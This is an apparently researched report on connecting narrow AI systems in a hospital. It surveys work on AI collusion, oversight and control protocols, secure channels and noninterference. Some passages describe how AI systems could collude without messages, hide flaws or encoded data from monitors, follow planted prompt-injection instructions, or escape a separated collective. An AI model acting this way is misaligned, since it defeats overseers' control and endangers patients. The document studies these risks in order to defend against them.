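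Franco and Gershenson (2026) are more pessimistic in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They consider an agent made of a language model and a computer that runs any program the model requests. If the agent runs one program and then a dangerous one, it is safe only if the first program never finishes. No general method can predict whether a program will finish, as has been known since the 1930s, so none can predict whether every such agent is safe. A method does exist for agents with limited memory and running time, but in the worst case it takes far too long to use. They also conclude that agents proven safe individually can become unsafe in a group.

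These results concern all possible agents, and particular ones may be much easier to check. The dose calculator doesn't run programs on request, and an engineer can list its possible outputs. In practice, the hospital should make sure that its two general models can't run code either.

### How far narrowness limits the group

If each AI system has few abilities, a group of them should have fewer dangerous combinations of abilities. How much this helps depends on whether the systems stay narrow after they are connected.

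The most ambitious plan for keeping them narrow is still Drexler's from 2015. Developers would strip a learner of its knowledge and then control everything they taught it, a step he called knowledge metering. Some facts, such as the vocabulary of Chinese, can't be worked out from general principles. If developers leave such facts out and control what comes in later, the specialist should never acquire them. To stop it from gradually learning from its work, they could restart it from the same stored state before each task.

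Drexler thought it could be extremely hard to judge how much a system might learn from ordinary, informal information about the world, because it may deduce things that nobody taught it, though he offered no experiments. The dose calculator receives a few coded facts, which give it little to work with. The note summariser reads letters, social histories and complaints, so it is harder to judge what it might learn.

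A more practical method is to take a general model and remove parts of it. Michaud and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to make an even smaller model for Python programming. They removed the parts that seemed to matter least for Python, then trained the rest a little more. This was more efficient than training a small model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. However, removing parts at random worked about as well after the extra training, which suggests that Python skill is spread throughout the model. The researchers did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other skills. A supplier who sells a reduced model as a specialist may likewise know that it can do its intended task but not what else it can do.

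Developers can also filter the training data so that a model never learns the unwanted subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their simplest filter discarded any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The models trained on filtered data did badly on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, far more than methods applied after training could withstand.

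The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is probably the most important finding for anyone who wants to connect narrow systems. Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to read and reason, so a model that is ignorant of a subject in isolation may become competent in it once another system sends it documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some extra protection. None of the defences they tested held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

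It is unclear how well filtering withstands retraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. After filtering, the largest model needed retraining on only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Combining filtering with interruptions every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, some 20 times as much. The combined method did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, though much less than to their knowledge of medicine.

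The two teams used models of different sizes and different tests, so the 0.1 million tokens may not contradict the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues report. Predicting the text of medical papers depends partly on style, which a model may learn sooner than the facts it needs to answer exam questions. Both results also concern someone who can change the model itself. A message through a channel doesn't do that, so retraining matters to the hospital mainly when a supplier does it, while a model's use of the information it is given matters every day.

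### Narrow models and narrow roles

Most of what a group of truly narrow models can do is predictable from what its members produce. The scan reader outputs a code from a fixed list and the dose calculator outputs a dose, so the pair can't write an email or search a network.

A general model in a narrow role keeps its other abilities, so its usual outputs are a poor guide to what it could do once connected. In the framework that Jones and colleagues use, combining copies of a single model is no different from using that model several times, and an attacker gains only where the models have complementary strengths. The note summariser and the pharmacy orderer have the same base model, so connecting them probably adds little skill, but it does give them more access. The summariser can read everything in a patient's record and the orderer can release drugs. If one can influence the other, a single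 general model can in effect do both.

So when the hospital works out what its general models could do together, it should assume that each can do anything the base model can, regardless of its assigned role, and then combine their permissions.

There is nonetheless a good case that modular systems are easier to control than one large system. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions between the agents instead of an opaque process inside one model. If the hospital replaced all four systems with one general model and it ordered the wrong dose, investigators would have to rely on the model's own explanation or study its internal workings to find out why. With four systems, they could compare the finding, the facts and the dose, see where the error began, and replace the system responsible.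 They could also test the scan reader on thousands of old scans without involving the other systems.

This advantage depends on people being able to read the messages and on the systems having no other important links. It also weakens as the group grows. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that a patchwork AGI might go unrecognised, and that responsibility is hard to assign when many agents contribute to an outcome. The case for modularity seems obviously strong for four systems with fixed messages, but much less convincing for hundreds of general agents that write to each other freely.

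### Counting the combinations

If safe systems can form an unsafe group, someone has to test the groups. With n systems, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Ten systems form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 groups in all. At one working day per group, a single tester would need about four years. Updating any one system would require retesting 511 of those groups, and adding an eleventh would create another 1,023.

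Fixing the permitted connections shortens the list of groups to test together, because only connected groups need a joint test. If a group splits into two parts with no connection between them, neither part can affect the other, so the tester can examine them separately.

| Ten systems | Connections | Groups to test |
|---|---|---|
| Any system may contact any other | 45 | 1,013 |
| One central system connects to the other nine | 9 | 511 |
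| The systems form a chain, each connected to the next | 9 | 45 |

The last two layouts have the same number of connections, but the central system makes the list more than eleven times as long, a difference operators would miss if they counted only connections.

The shorter list accounts only for what the systems do among themselves, not for a person who can use several unconnected systems, like the attacker in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. To limit that risk, the hospital has to restrict which accounts can use which systems. Groups connected by hidden links also have to go back on the list.

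In Spera's model, capabilities only accumulate, so if the whole group can't reach anything forbidden, no smaller group can either. Checking the whole group could then replace all the other checks. Real systems don't always behave like this, because one member may prevent harm that the others would cause. If the note summariser fails and the other three keep working, they might order a blood thinner for a patient whose record warns against it. The hospital should therefore test the whole group both with every system working and with each one missing.

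### The hospital's joint abilities

Four systems can form 11 groups of two or more. The three planned channels all lead to or from the dose calculator, so they connect only seven of these groups. The pharmacy orderer also links back to the note summariser through the patient record, which adds an eighth. The table assumes that no person intervenes.

| Connected systems | What they can do together | Harm to test for |
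|---|---|---|
| Scan reader, dose calculator | Propose a dose from an image | A false finding leads to a precise and convincing dose |
| Note summariser, dose calculator | Fit a dose to the facts in a record | An instruction hidden in a letter changes the dose |
| Dose calculator, pharmacy orderer | Order a dose that nobody chose | One wrong setting affects every patient who needs the drug |
| Note summariser, pharmacy orderer (through the record) | Treat an earlier order as an established medicine | A mistaken order leads to its own renewal |
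| Scan reader, note summariser, dose calculator | Propose a complete treatment | The finding and the facts belong to different patients |
| Scan reader, dose calculator, pharmacy orderer | Order a drug while the summariser is offline | The calculator fills in missing facts and ignores an allergy |
| Note summariser, dose calculator, pharmacy orderer | Adjust a treatment when the record changes | A forged letter obtains a drug |
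| All four | Go from a scan to a drug | Each output is within its limits, but the treatment is wrong |

None of the abilities in the table comes close to general intelligence, and the hospital wants several of them. Five of the eight groups include the pharmacy orderer. If a pharmacist has to approve every order, those five groups can only propose treatments, and a mistaken order isn't carried out before she reviews it. The list also depends on the limits placed on the two general models. If either could run code or send messages outside its channel, the hospital would have to add abilities unrelated to medicine and could not know when the list was complete.

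## Whether connected systems would collude

Most of the harms in the hospital's list could happen by accident, with each system working as intended. Collusion is different because the systems would have to coordinate against the people who run them. If they could do that, checks between them would be of little use. For instance, the hospital might ask the pharmacy orderer to flag suspicious doses, but this wouldn't protect anyone if the orderer were colluding with the system that caused them.

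*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same weakness in plans for controlling much more advanced AI. These plans tend to rely on different systems having different objectives, so collusion undermines them immediately. Researchers have disagreed for years about how likely collusion is. Most of their arguments concern systems far more capable than any hospital needs, and some do not hold for narrow systems.

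### Drexler's case that designers can prevent it

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions but do so far better than people can. Oracles could help solve hard problems, including problems of AI safety, but nobody could be sure their answers were honest. An obvious remedy is to have several oracles check each other's answers. Drexler rejects the usual objection that they would all collude. He thinks collusion is fragile, and that designers can arrange a group of systems to make it very difficult or impossible.

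Drexler treats each oracle as a system that might have a reason to deceive people. His argument depends on designers being able to control what information reaches the systems, both during development and in use. It doesn't depend on limiting the systems' intelligence, as he later pointed out to a critic.

The 2019 report lists five conditions that make collusion harder. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), in which Drexler restates the argument, also includes limited communication, which makes six:

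- The deception needs many participants, and each additional system is one more that has to go along with it.
- The deception fails unless everyone joins. If one honest critic can expose a false answer, winning over nine critics out of ten achieves nothing.
- The systems have different histories and objectives. A system that earns its reward by finding faults loses out if it keeps quiet about one.
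- Information flows only through a few limited channels, so the systems have trouble agreeing on a plan or changing it.
- Each system makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do. It can't punish a partner for breaking ranks, as the pricing algorithms did when a competitor cut its price.
- The systems don't share knowledge of their situation, such as which other systems exist and who checks their answers.

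The opposite conditions make collusion easier. The worst case is a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly.

Drexler's conditions are fairly practical, because developers have ordinary reasons to want most of them. Competing proposals tend to improve the best answer, and a varied set of critics finds more mistakes. A fixed model that remembers nothing between questions gives more stable results. To reproduce a run exactly, designers may deny the systems a shared clock, which also makes it harder for the systems to act at the same moment.

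By 2025 he had extended the idea from questions to large projects. Competing models propose plans, people choose a plan with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. No single system controls the whole project.

The first of the six conditions is weaker than it looks. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier for a plotter to find enough allies for a coup. When a critic raised this example, Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both points can be true. Adding a system makes a deception harder if every system must join, but if any two are enough, going from two systems to three raises the number of possible conspiring pairs from one to three. Whether one dissenter can stop an order therefore matters much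 more to the hospital than how many systems it has.

### When joining in would pay

A small calculation makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a system can either join a deception or report it. It gains G if it joins and all the others do too, and loses L if it joins and one of them reports it. Reporting the deception itself earns R. If q is the probability that all the others join, then joining pays when:

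qG − (1 − q)L > R

If G and L are both 10 and R is 1, which are invented values, joining is worthwhile only if q is above 0.55. If there are five other systems and each joins independently with a probability of 0.9, q is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so joining is just worthwhile. With ten others, q falls to about 0.35 and the system does better by reporting.

Drexler's conditions affect different parts of this calculation. Requiring more systems to join lowers q, and so do differences between the systems. Rewarding critics for the faults they find raises R. Limiting communication makes it harder for would-be conspirators to raise q by reassuring each other. But the multiplication is valid only if the systems decide independently, which is the assumption Drexler's critics reject.

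### Cooperation without messages

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's view that if you can't achieve a goal safely with one AI, you shouldn't imagine you can do it with two or more. Christiano thinks this view is an important mistake.

The argument for Yudkowsky's side is that if 20 systems are much more intelligent than people and would all do better by cooperating, it seems rash to assume that people can prevent it. The systems might not even need to exchange messages. Each could simulate a range of systems it might be dealing with to work out how the others probably reason, and cooperate if enough of them would do the same. Their decisions would then not be independent, and q could be close to 1 however many systems there were. People couldn't join this agreement, because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough to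 know whether an offer to cooperate is genuine.

Giving the systems different goals may do little to prevent collusion. Suppose two systems want control of the same resources for incompatible purposes, and people will switch both off unless the systems cooperate. Each system values having control at 1 and anything else at 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of ½, compared with 0 if they don't cooperate. Both therefore have reason to cooperate, even though only one can get control.

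The result changes if each system dislikes the other's success as much as it values its own. Winning is then worth 1 and losing is worth −1, so the coin toss is worth 0 on average, the same as being switched off, and neither system has a reason to cooperate. However, making the systems' goals exact opposites would require very precise control over them, which current training methods don't seem to provide. Some people who are more sympathetic to Drexler think that reversing an objective is fairly easy. They also argue that systems with incompatible goals would eventually turn on each other, and might ally with people instead. Even if they are right, an alliance between the systems could do a lot of damage before it broke up.

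Drexler anticipated part of this argument in 2019. He wrote that a system clever enough to infer that others like itself exist would also infer that there are systems unlike itself, including some whose job is to find deception, and so should conclude that colluding is risky. Someone defending his approach added that a system which receives only a question can't tell whether the question is real or part of a test, and that training will have penalised false answers in tests. These replies are reasonable, but they work only if the systems looking for deception really are different from the ones they check, and if the content of the questions doesn't reveal which ones are tests.

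Even critics who expect superintelligent systems to collude accept that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating. They object that weaker systems couldn't protect the world from stronger ones that somebody else builds a few months later. In a forum exchange included in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answers that systems with a limited task can still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and security testing, and that people could use them to prepare defences in advance. A hospital that wants the right dose of a blood thinner doesn't have to settle this dispute, because weaker systems can work out the dose.

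### Copies of the same model

Adam Jermyn, responding to Drexler, thought that copies were a more immediate problem. A system that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice. It then has no reason to stop colluding, so q is 1 and adding more copies makes no difference. Jermyn considered this kind of collusion reasonably likely and said there was no known way to prevent it. He also doubted some of the other conditions. Language models learn from much the same text, so it is hard to keep them from sharing knowledge, and many will run on the internet, where limits on communication are difficult to enforce.

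A forum discussion, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, argues that AI in practice looks more like one system running many times than the variety of services Drexler described, because all the copies of ChatGPT are identical. This fairly describes one product, but an operator can still combine models from different suppliers. Operators may not do so, since using one model for everything is simpler and often cheaper.

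Drexler accepts that copies need careful treatment. Identical copies always "collude" in the trivial sense that they give the same answer to the same question, so an operator should sometimes count any number of them as a single source of information. But he thinks some safeguards work even on copies. Limiting communication prevents any coordination that depends on new information. Operators can also save a copy's state and run it repeatedly from that point with different inputs to see how its answers change. And they don't have to use copies for the most important roles, such as proposing an answer and criticising it.

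Suppose the hospital's checking program catches 80% of false summaries. Adding a second program with the same success rate and independent errors would reduce the share that gets through from 20% to 4%. If the second program is an exact copy and receives the same input, the share stays at 20%, whether the copies are colluding or just making the same mistake.

Another respondent, Vladimir Nesov, worried that a very capable system might deceive others without any outward sign. Systems checking it would then need some way to examine its internal workings. Drexler largely agreed. He has also warned that people may be unable to interpret messages correctly even when they are in ordinary language. Another AI system may be able to explain them, but he thinks relying on that would be unwise.

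### What each side has to assume

Drexler claims that some arrangements of systems prevent collusion. He told Jermyn that an example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute this, because the opposing claim is that collusion is inevitable in all of them. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, since people have to decide which approaches are likely to work. Jermyn is right when it comes to operators, because a hospital, for example, buys one particular arrangement, and that arrangement is no safer because a better one could exist.

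An operator who relies on Drexler's argument must believe that it controls the information reaching each system, that the systems it uses as critics differ in ways that matter, and that one critic's objection will stop the action. Yudkowsky's side assumes that the systems can predict each other accurately, care about something beyond their current task, and expect to gain enough from colluding to risk being caught. Christiano complained that the case for inevitable collusion rests on many unstated assumptions, and Drexler quotes him with approval. But Drexler's opponents could make a similar complaint about his own argument, which depends heavily on the systems being "diverse", a property that is hard to measure.

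On a sensible middle view, Drexler is right that collusion can be made very unlikely in large, carefully designed groups, while Yudkowsky is right about two systems with few constraints, such as a pair of AIs debating in front of a human judge. The more capable the two debaters become, the more likely they are to collude. This fits the calculation, because in a pair each system has only one other to predict.

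### Cutting a few systems off from the rest

Collective separation, a 2020 proposal, concerns a very capable AI made up of many members, either copies of one system or systems trained together. It is based on a guess that the tasks which need the most intelligence need the least contact with the world. For example, a sealed computer can output a new scientific theory as a short piece of text, while a personal assistant needs constant internet access but not exceptional intelligence.

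If this is right, operators could give each task either high intelligence or wide access, but not both. That is difficult with a single neural network, because removing parts usually requires retraining the rest. With a collective, operators can use fewer members and restrict communication between groups.

For a new kind of power plant, for example, the whole collective would first work out the physics in near-total isolation. A smaller group of copies of the members that know the subject would then design the plant and work with people on prototypes. An even smaller group would run the finished plant. The hope is that a few members can run one plant almost as well as the entire collective could, and that people can secure them much more easily.

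The proposal itself identifies the serious problem that the collective could plan ahead. It might design a plant with hidden security flaws and share the blueprint with every member before they were separated. Once separated, the groups would not need to communicate. The design group would reproduce the blueprint from memory, and the group running the plant would exploit the flaws.

One remedy is to take the small groups from an earlier version of the collective, saved before it had thought about power plants. This may not work if the collective already knows a lot about people, since it could predict how they would use it and plan in advance. A more promising remedy is to give the full collective only abstract problems and never tell it much about human society. Small groups could work with real-world information, but operators would shut them down afterwards without letting them report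 back to the collective. This would probably make the collective perform somewhat worse.

The developer would enforce all this by keeping the system's code secret and renting out access through cloud computers. Customers could use the full collective only for batches of work with short outputs, but the rules for small groups would be looser. The proposal is presented as speculative and as an extra layer of protection, not the main solution.

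Readers found several ways around it. An outsider could hide instructions in an innocent-looking request, and a single member could hide code in its reply. If the member had memorised the design of a more powerful AI while in the collective, the outsider might then run that design on an unprotected machine. Readers also objected that, to stay ahead of competitors, operators would gradually increase the intelligence they allowed for each task.

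Another critic doubted that even one member would be secure if it were as capable as a hundred talented people working together. He estimated a 98% chance that it would build a rapport with its handlers, an 80% chance that it would persuade them to give it more power, and a 30% chance that it would escape. These estimates are guesses, not based on data, but his objection does identify a weakness in the proposal, because separating a system from its partners would not stop it from influencing the people who work with it.

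Dividing a superintelligent collective doesn't undo any plans it made beforehand. The hospital has no such collective, but it faces a more ordinary version of the problem, because separating its two general models doesn't undo whatever training they share.

### Systems without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that if two AI systems can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, and nobody has to program them to collude. It warns that narrow agents that try to preserve themselves and have complementary skills might escape human control together, even if none of them knew enough to do it alone.

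The paper favours building AI that isn't an agent at all. It describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its affordances and its goal-directedness, meaning a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. A system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper discusses, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Making a system narrow restricts its intelligence, and limiting its permissions restricts its affordances. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and would only answer questions.

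It would have two parts. A world model would produce theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and are short. An inference machine would then answer each question by combining what the theories predict:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system sums over all the theories, so if one implies that a drug will harm a patient and an equally good one implies that it won't, the system reports an intermediate probability of harm instead of choosing one theory and sounding certain. Every question has one correct probability according to the world model. A perfectly trained system therefore couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the world, which it would have to do to take part in a deception.

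Real systems would only approximate this, because nobody can add up every possible theory. A neural network would have to estimate the result, and the paper leaves the resulting errors to further research. The Scientist AI is a research plan. When the paper appeared in 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on theories from particular fields that a fairly small network could produce.

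The software around such a system can also reintroduce goals. If someone repeatedly asked the system what an agent would do next and carried out each answer, the combination would be an agent. The paper's proposed safeguard is to have the Scientist AI also check questions and answers, and block any whose estimated probability of harm is too high. It could check the actions of ordinary agents in the same way, provided it was at least as capable as they were. If one instance checked another, they would have no reason to collude, since neither has goals, but as copies they could still share a blind spot.

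The paper defines a goal broadly enough to include systems that don't pose the danger at issue. Under its definition, a classifier has a preference if its developers artificially gave one category twice the weight of another. A scan reader whose developers treated a missed clot as twice as bad as a false alarm would qualify, but it would be harmless in the relevant sense because it has no plan to cause clots and no way to carry one out. A hospital can reasonably worry more about whether a system can pursue a preference through other systems than about whether it has one.

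### Which arguments apply to the hospital

Drexler's six conditions give very different results for the hospital's two kinds of system. The table describes the hospital after it has made the repairs to its isolated systems and connected them through the three planned channels, with a pharmacist approving each order.

| What makes collusion harder | Scan reader and dose calculator | Note summariser and pharmacy orderer |
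|---|---|---|
| Many systems have to join | Neither can join a plan | Two may be enough |
| One refusal stops the deception | The pharmacist can refuse | The pharmacist can refuse |
| The systems differ | Different data and tasks | Same base model |
| Channels are few and limited | One finding code per scan | Coded facts and doses in one direction, the patient record in the other |
| Each decision stands alone | No memory between patients | No memory of their own, but earlier orders stay in the record |
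| Little shared knowledge of the situation | No knowledge of other systems | General knowledge of hospitals and of AI |

The dose calculator has no model of other agents, so it can't predict whether the pharmacy orderer would keep a secret. Yudkowsky's argument about prediction therefore doesn't apply to it. Neither does the argument about copies, because recognising a copy requires some idea of what a copy is, nor the warning about narrow agents, which concerns systems that try to preserve themselves. The dose calculator could still further someone else's plan by working correctly from false information, but it wouldn't be part of any agreement.

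*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises the more speculative possibility that harmful goals could emerge from large numbers of simple systems, even if no single system has them. It is hard to see how this would happen with two fixed programs and one finding code, but it would deserve more attention in a network of hundreds of systems that learned from each other.

Collusion is harder to rule out for the two general models. Drexler points out that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a strictly limited task. A translation program may need knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only translates text. The note summariser's task is similarly limited. However, a language model can imitate an agent if its input leads it to, and it has enough knowledge of people and AI systems to reason about what another model might do. Language-model agents have already coordinated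 without being told to, in both the pricing experiments and the July 2026 incident.

The hospital's models have no incentive to collude. Neither is rewarded for a wrong dose, and nothing in their work rewards them for hiding each other's errors. Two things could change this. An attacker who placed instructions in both models' inputs could give them a common goal, although the attacker would then be doing the planning. The supplier could also give them a shared reward by retraining both on pharmacists' corrections, but the hospital can refuse this in its contract.

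Connecting the systems also removes some of the people who might object. Once the radiologist and the doctor no longer carry the results, only the pharmacist can stop an order. The gated arrangement therefore does worse on one of Drexler's most important conditions unless the hospital adds other ways to stop one.

Those checks don't have to be intelligent. One argument on Yudkowsky's side is that AI systems built to catch each other's deceptions have to reason about deception and other minds, which a cautious designer would rather avoid. The hospital can avoid this by using ordinary software where it can check the facts. A short program could compare the kidney function that the summariser reports with the laboratory's result and stop the order if they differ. Neither model could persuade the program, and it shares no training with them.

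Some checks need a language model, such as deciding whether a letter belongs to the patient. For these, the hospital should use a model with a different base from the summariser's, start it afresh for each patient, and judge it on the errors it finds instead of the number of orders that go through. The extra cost of a second supplier would be hard to justify by the risk of collusion between two hospital programs, but shared errors are a more common problem and make it easier to justify.

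## The security properties a channel needs

Drexler's conditions favour few, limited channels, but an engineer couldn't build a channel from that description alone. The standard secure channel in engineering protects two parties against outsiders. Each party can be sure who the other is (authenticity), nobody can alter a message unnoticed (integrity), and nobody else can read it (confidentiality). A web browser relies on all three when it connects to a bank's website.

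Without authenticity, an intruder on the hospital's network could pose as the dose calculator and send the pharmacy orderer a dose. But all three protections cover only how a message is delivered, not whether its content is true. If a planted instruction makes the note summariser falsely report that a patient's kidneys are healthy, an encrypted link will still deliver that report privately, unaltered and from its true sender.

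Confidentiality could even make things worse. If only the summariser and the dose calculator hold the keys, the gateway can't check what passes between them, and investigators looking into a wrong dose would have a log of unreadable messages. Encryption should stop outsiders from reading the messages but let the hospital's own overseers read them. One way to do this is for the gateway to decrypt each message, check and store it, and encrypt it again for the recipient. The gateway would then hold readable copies of every message, which would make it an obvious target for intruders.

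Even a device built only for encryption needs to check the data it leaves unencrypted. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes such a device, placed between a computer and a network. It encrypts message bodies but sends addresses around the cipher on a separate line, because the network must read them to deliver the messages. The software on the computer's side was too large and complex to verify, and it might send whole messages down this bypass. The design therefore puts a small program, called a "censor", on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate addresses. Rushby expected a fairly simple censor to reduce illicit traffic to an acceptable level, but did not claim it would stop all of it. A gateway between AI systems does much the same job, also because nobody can verify the models on either side of it.

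### Seven further properties

First, every message must be mediated, meaning that it passes through the gateway. The hospital's shared folder broke this rule because the note summariser could leave a file where the pharmacy orderer would read it, bypassing the gateway's checks.

Each channel must also carry messages in only one direction. If the orderer could reply to the dose calculator that a dose didn't match the tablets in stock, the calculator might round the dose up, and after a few exchanges the two could settle on an amount that neither would have proposed at first. Even a receipt marked "accepted" or "rejected" would give the sender information about the recipient, so the gateway should issue receipts itself without waiting for the recipient.

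Typed content prevents a system from passing on a planted instruction as text. If the sender also has to state units, the gateway can reject a weight given in pounds when the receiver expects kilograms. Types restrict only the form of a message, so a false value can still get through.

A channel has bounded capacity if it limits how much information can pass in a given time. Typed content doesn't guarantee this, because a message with a hundred fields, sent a thousand times a second, could carry a whole patient record. An intruder who controlled the summariser could encode a patient's history in details that nobody looks at, such as the last digit of each weight.

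Authenticity shows which program sent a message, but the hospital also needs to know where the content came from. The summariser may have taken a kidney result from the laboratory or from a remark in a letter, and the dose calculator has no way to distinguish them. If the message carried a label naming the source, the gateway could accept kidney results only when they came from the laboratory. The label could also identify a medicine as one the pharmacy orderer ordered yesterday, so that a mistaken order isn't later treated as an established fact. A model that has followed a planted instruction may name the wrong source, so ordinary software should attach the label or check it against the record.

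Overseers must be able to read the messages, not just store them. A supplier might offer to replace the finding codes with the long lists of numbers that models use internally, because these carry more detail. Investigators could then have a complete log and still not know why a patient received the wrong dose. The systems don't need to see how they are monitored. Babcock and colleagues want containment to stop an AI from learning the details of the "tripwires" that detect dangerous behaviour, and the hospital could similarly hide the gateway's alarm settings from its two general models.

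Finally, staff must be able to cut a link. If the scan reader starts to report a clot in every image after an update, staff need to stop its findings from reaching the dose calculator within minutes and continue treating patients. Cutting the link is safe only if the calculator proposes no dose when a finding is missing. If it used the last finding it had received instead, cutting the link would cause new errors. Staff also need enough practice to pass findings on by hand, as they did before the systems were connected.

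### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, means that one party's actions make no difference to anything another party can observe. Unlike the properties above, which describe how to build a channel, it describes what one party can learn or cause through a system, whatever the system's design.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a formal version for a machine that starts in a known state, accepts one action at a time and returns an output for each. Let α be any sequence of actions by all the machine's users, v the observer, and a the action that v takes next. A function called purge deletes from α every action by a party that must not affect v. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a:

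output(α, a) = output(purge(α, v), a)

Each side is what the observer sees when it takes action a after the given sequence. In the hospital, the observer could be the pharmacy, and the deleted actions could be a psychiatrist's entries in the patient's record. If the pharmacy sees the same order with and without those entries, whatever else has happened, the entries don't interfere with the pharmacy.

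Nobody can test every sequence of actions, because sequences can be of any length. Goguen and Meseguer later showed that noninterference holds for all of them if single steps meet three conditions. First, states of the machine that look the same to the observer must give the observer the same output. Second, two such states must still look the same to the observer after the same action. Third, an action by a party that must not affect the observer must leave the machine in a state that looks the same to the observer as the one before.

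Older security rules listed which files each program could read or write. According to Rushby, it is easy to build a system that follows such rules exactly and is still obviously insecure. Noninterference also covers indirect effects. It fails if one program can tell that another has locked a file, even if neither reads the other's data.

The definition is harder to apply to a language model because it assumes that the same actions always produce the same outputs, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Nobody can sort a large model's internal states into alike and unlike ones either. It is more realistic to prove a property of the gateway and assume that the models may send anything. If the gateway never forwards the psychiatrist's entries or anything that depends on them, the result holds however the models behave. But the gateway can't always detect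 what a value depends on, since the entries a model has read might influence the weight it reports. To rule that out, the hospital would have to remove the entries before the summariser reads the record.

### Permitted flows

Full noninterference between the hospital's systems would make connecting them pointless. A patient's failing kidneys should change the drug dose, and a pharmacist who sees an unusually low dose may guess the reason. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, consider it unrealistic to expect complete independence between a system's secret and visible activity, and say some interactions between the two may not be breaches. Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System*, list hospitals among institutions with secrets to protect, and observe that people generally want to share secrets, but under tight control.

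Designers could forbid all flows of one kind and then grant exceptions, as military systems of the 1970s and 1980s often did. Rushby's 1981 paper describes the trouble this caused. One such system, the ACCAT Guard, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a security officer had to read each message going down and decide whether to release it. Its designers built it on a core program that allowed information to flow only upwards, so every downward message needed software with permission to break that rule. Checking that software took far more resources than they had planned.

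Rushby preferred to state which parties may affect which others, and by what route. The encryption device's purpose is to send messages, so the computer's side must affect the network's side, but only through the cipher or the censored bypass. The hospital could state its policy the same way.

| System | May directly affect | By what route |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | Dose calculator | The channel for findings |
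| Note summariser | Dose calculator | The channel for patient facts |
| Dose calculator | Pharmacy orderer | The channel for doses, after a pharmacist approves |
| Pharmacy orderer | Note summariser | Orders in the patient record, labelled as an AI system's |

The table forbids any direct effect that it doesn't list. For example, the note summariser may affect the pharmacy orderer through the dose calculator, but must not send the orderer anything directly. The original definition of noninterference can't express this kind of rule. It covers only whether deleting the summariser's actions changes what the orderer receives, and here it should. Haigh and Young's later definition also accounts for the actions that follow, so the summariser's action may affect the orderer only if the dose calculator acts in between.

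Experts found this hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer recognised that their first attempt to handle permitted routes was incorrect. Rushby argued in 1992 that a central theorem of Haigh and Young's was also wrong, and he used a computer to check the proof of his replacement. The hospital should be wary of any supplier whose only evidence for such a policy is a diagram of the permitted routes. Even a correct proof shows only that information takes the permitted route. As Rushby points out, specifying what the components on that route must do is a separate problem. A gateway that approved every message would therefore satisfy the policy.

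Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, studies the related problem of whether a policy still holds when designers later divide one component into several and specify the flows between the parts. The hospital would face this problem if the supplier split the summariser into one model that reads letters and another that reads laboratory results.

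### Separate machines inside one machine

The easiest way to limit a system to known routes is to give it its own computer and connect only the permitted wires. In 1981 that was often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and a separation kernel makes one computer behave like several separate ones joined only by known communication lines. No program running on it should be able to detect the difference. Trusted components such as the censor, not the kernel, enforce the wider security policy.

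Rushby's example was a working kernel called the Secure User Environment. It gave each program a fixed part of the memory and permanent control of its own devices. The programs took turns, and each ran until it chose to give up the processor. The designers banned direct memory access, a fast way for devices to read and write memory, because it bypassed the computer's memory protection. These restrictions kept the kernel to about 5,000 words of memory, small enough for people to examine closely. By contrast, Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that every major product for isolating software had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

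To show that a kernel keeps programs apart, Rushby compared the shared computer with an imaginary private one for each program. Anything the kernel does for one program must affect that program exactly as a step on its private computer would, and must not change anything visible to the other programs. Similar conditions apply to devices.

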